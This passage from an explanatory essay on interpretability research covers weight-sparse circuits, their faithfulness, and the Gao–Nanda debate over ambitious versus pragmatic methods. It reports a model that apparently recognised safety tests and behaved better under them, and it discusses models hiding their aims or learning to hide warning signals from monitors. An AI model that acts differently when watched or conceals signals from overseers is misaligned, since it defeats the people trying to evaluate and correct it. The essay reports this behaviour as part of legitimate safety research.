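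They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The sparse model is still a substitute, so it may work differently from the dense one even though the two correspond.

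A circuit found in a sparse model may still be unfaithful to that model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results on tasks in ordinary English, such as choosing the right pronoun, but presents four lines of evidence that the circuit search produces unfaithful circuits. The search selects a small set of nodes that gets the answers right, without requiring it to behave like the whole model, so it could find a circuit that does the task in a way the model normally doesn't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations are an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

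*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share of these models' non-zero weights one at a time, which is not the case in dense models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes the parts easier to understand, but doesn't settle whether the search finds the right parts.

### Complete circuits or practical results

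In late 2025, Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, and Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had worked on sparse autoencoders, drew opposite conclusions about where the field should go.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges methods by how well they solve those problems. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the approximation error of sparse autoencoders, but decided in hindsight that this had taught them little. Zero error would be excellent, but nobody knew what researchers could do with an error that was smaller but still above zero. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly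 false.

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's safety tests. Researchers there suspected that it recognised the tests, so they subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested. Its misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda used the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue that partial understanding can be enough. Shlegeris had reached a similar view after causal scrubbing.

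Gao's reply to this trend, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, which may be misleading, whereas a debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. This difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be hiding its aims. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

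He thinks the field can measure progress towards complete explanations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers can start with weaker tests and gradually move to harder ones. As evidence of progress, he compares the 26 attention heads of the name circuit with sparse circuits for tasks of similar difficulty, which need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). He concedes that the comparison is difficult because his team built new models, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

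One commenter objected that full understanding is unattainable because it requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate the explanation. Strong but incomplete evidence is a more realistic goal, but self-repair and negative heads make even that difficult, and with that goal it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended Gao's approach, arguing that practical methods usually find a warning signal and then optimise against it. This could teach a model to hide the signal, whereas a deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause.

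The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind wants work on complete reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. They disagree mainly about how to judge that work. Nanda's team wants to judge it by results on practical tasks rather than by approximation error. The toy experiments support part of this position, since a substitute can have almost no error and still misrepresent the mechanism. But practical success doesn't establish the mechanism either. The researchers who changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour had a very incomplete understanding of why their intervention worked.

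The predicted mistakes with brackets come close to meeting both standards. Gao's team used a detailed explanation to predict how a model would fail on new inputs, and Google DeepMind's team explicitly accepts such predictions as a test of understanding. The DeepMind team would still want stronger reasons to study a model this small, because the findings may not apply to the most capable models.
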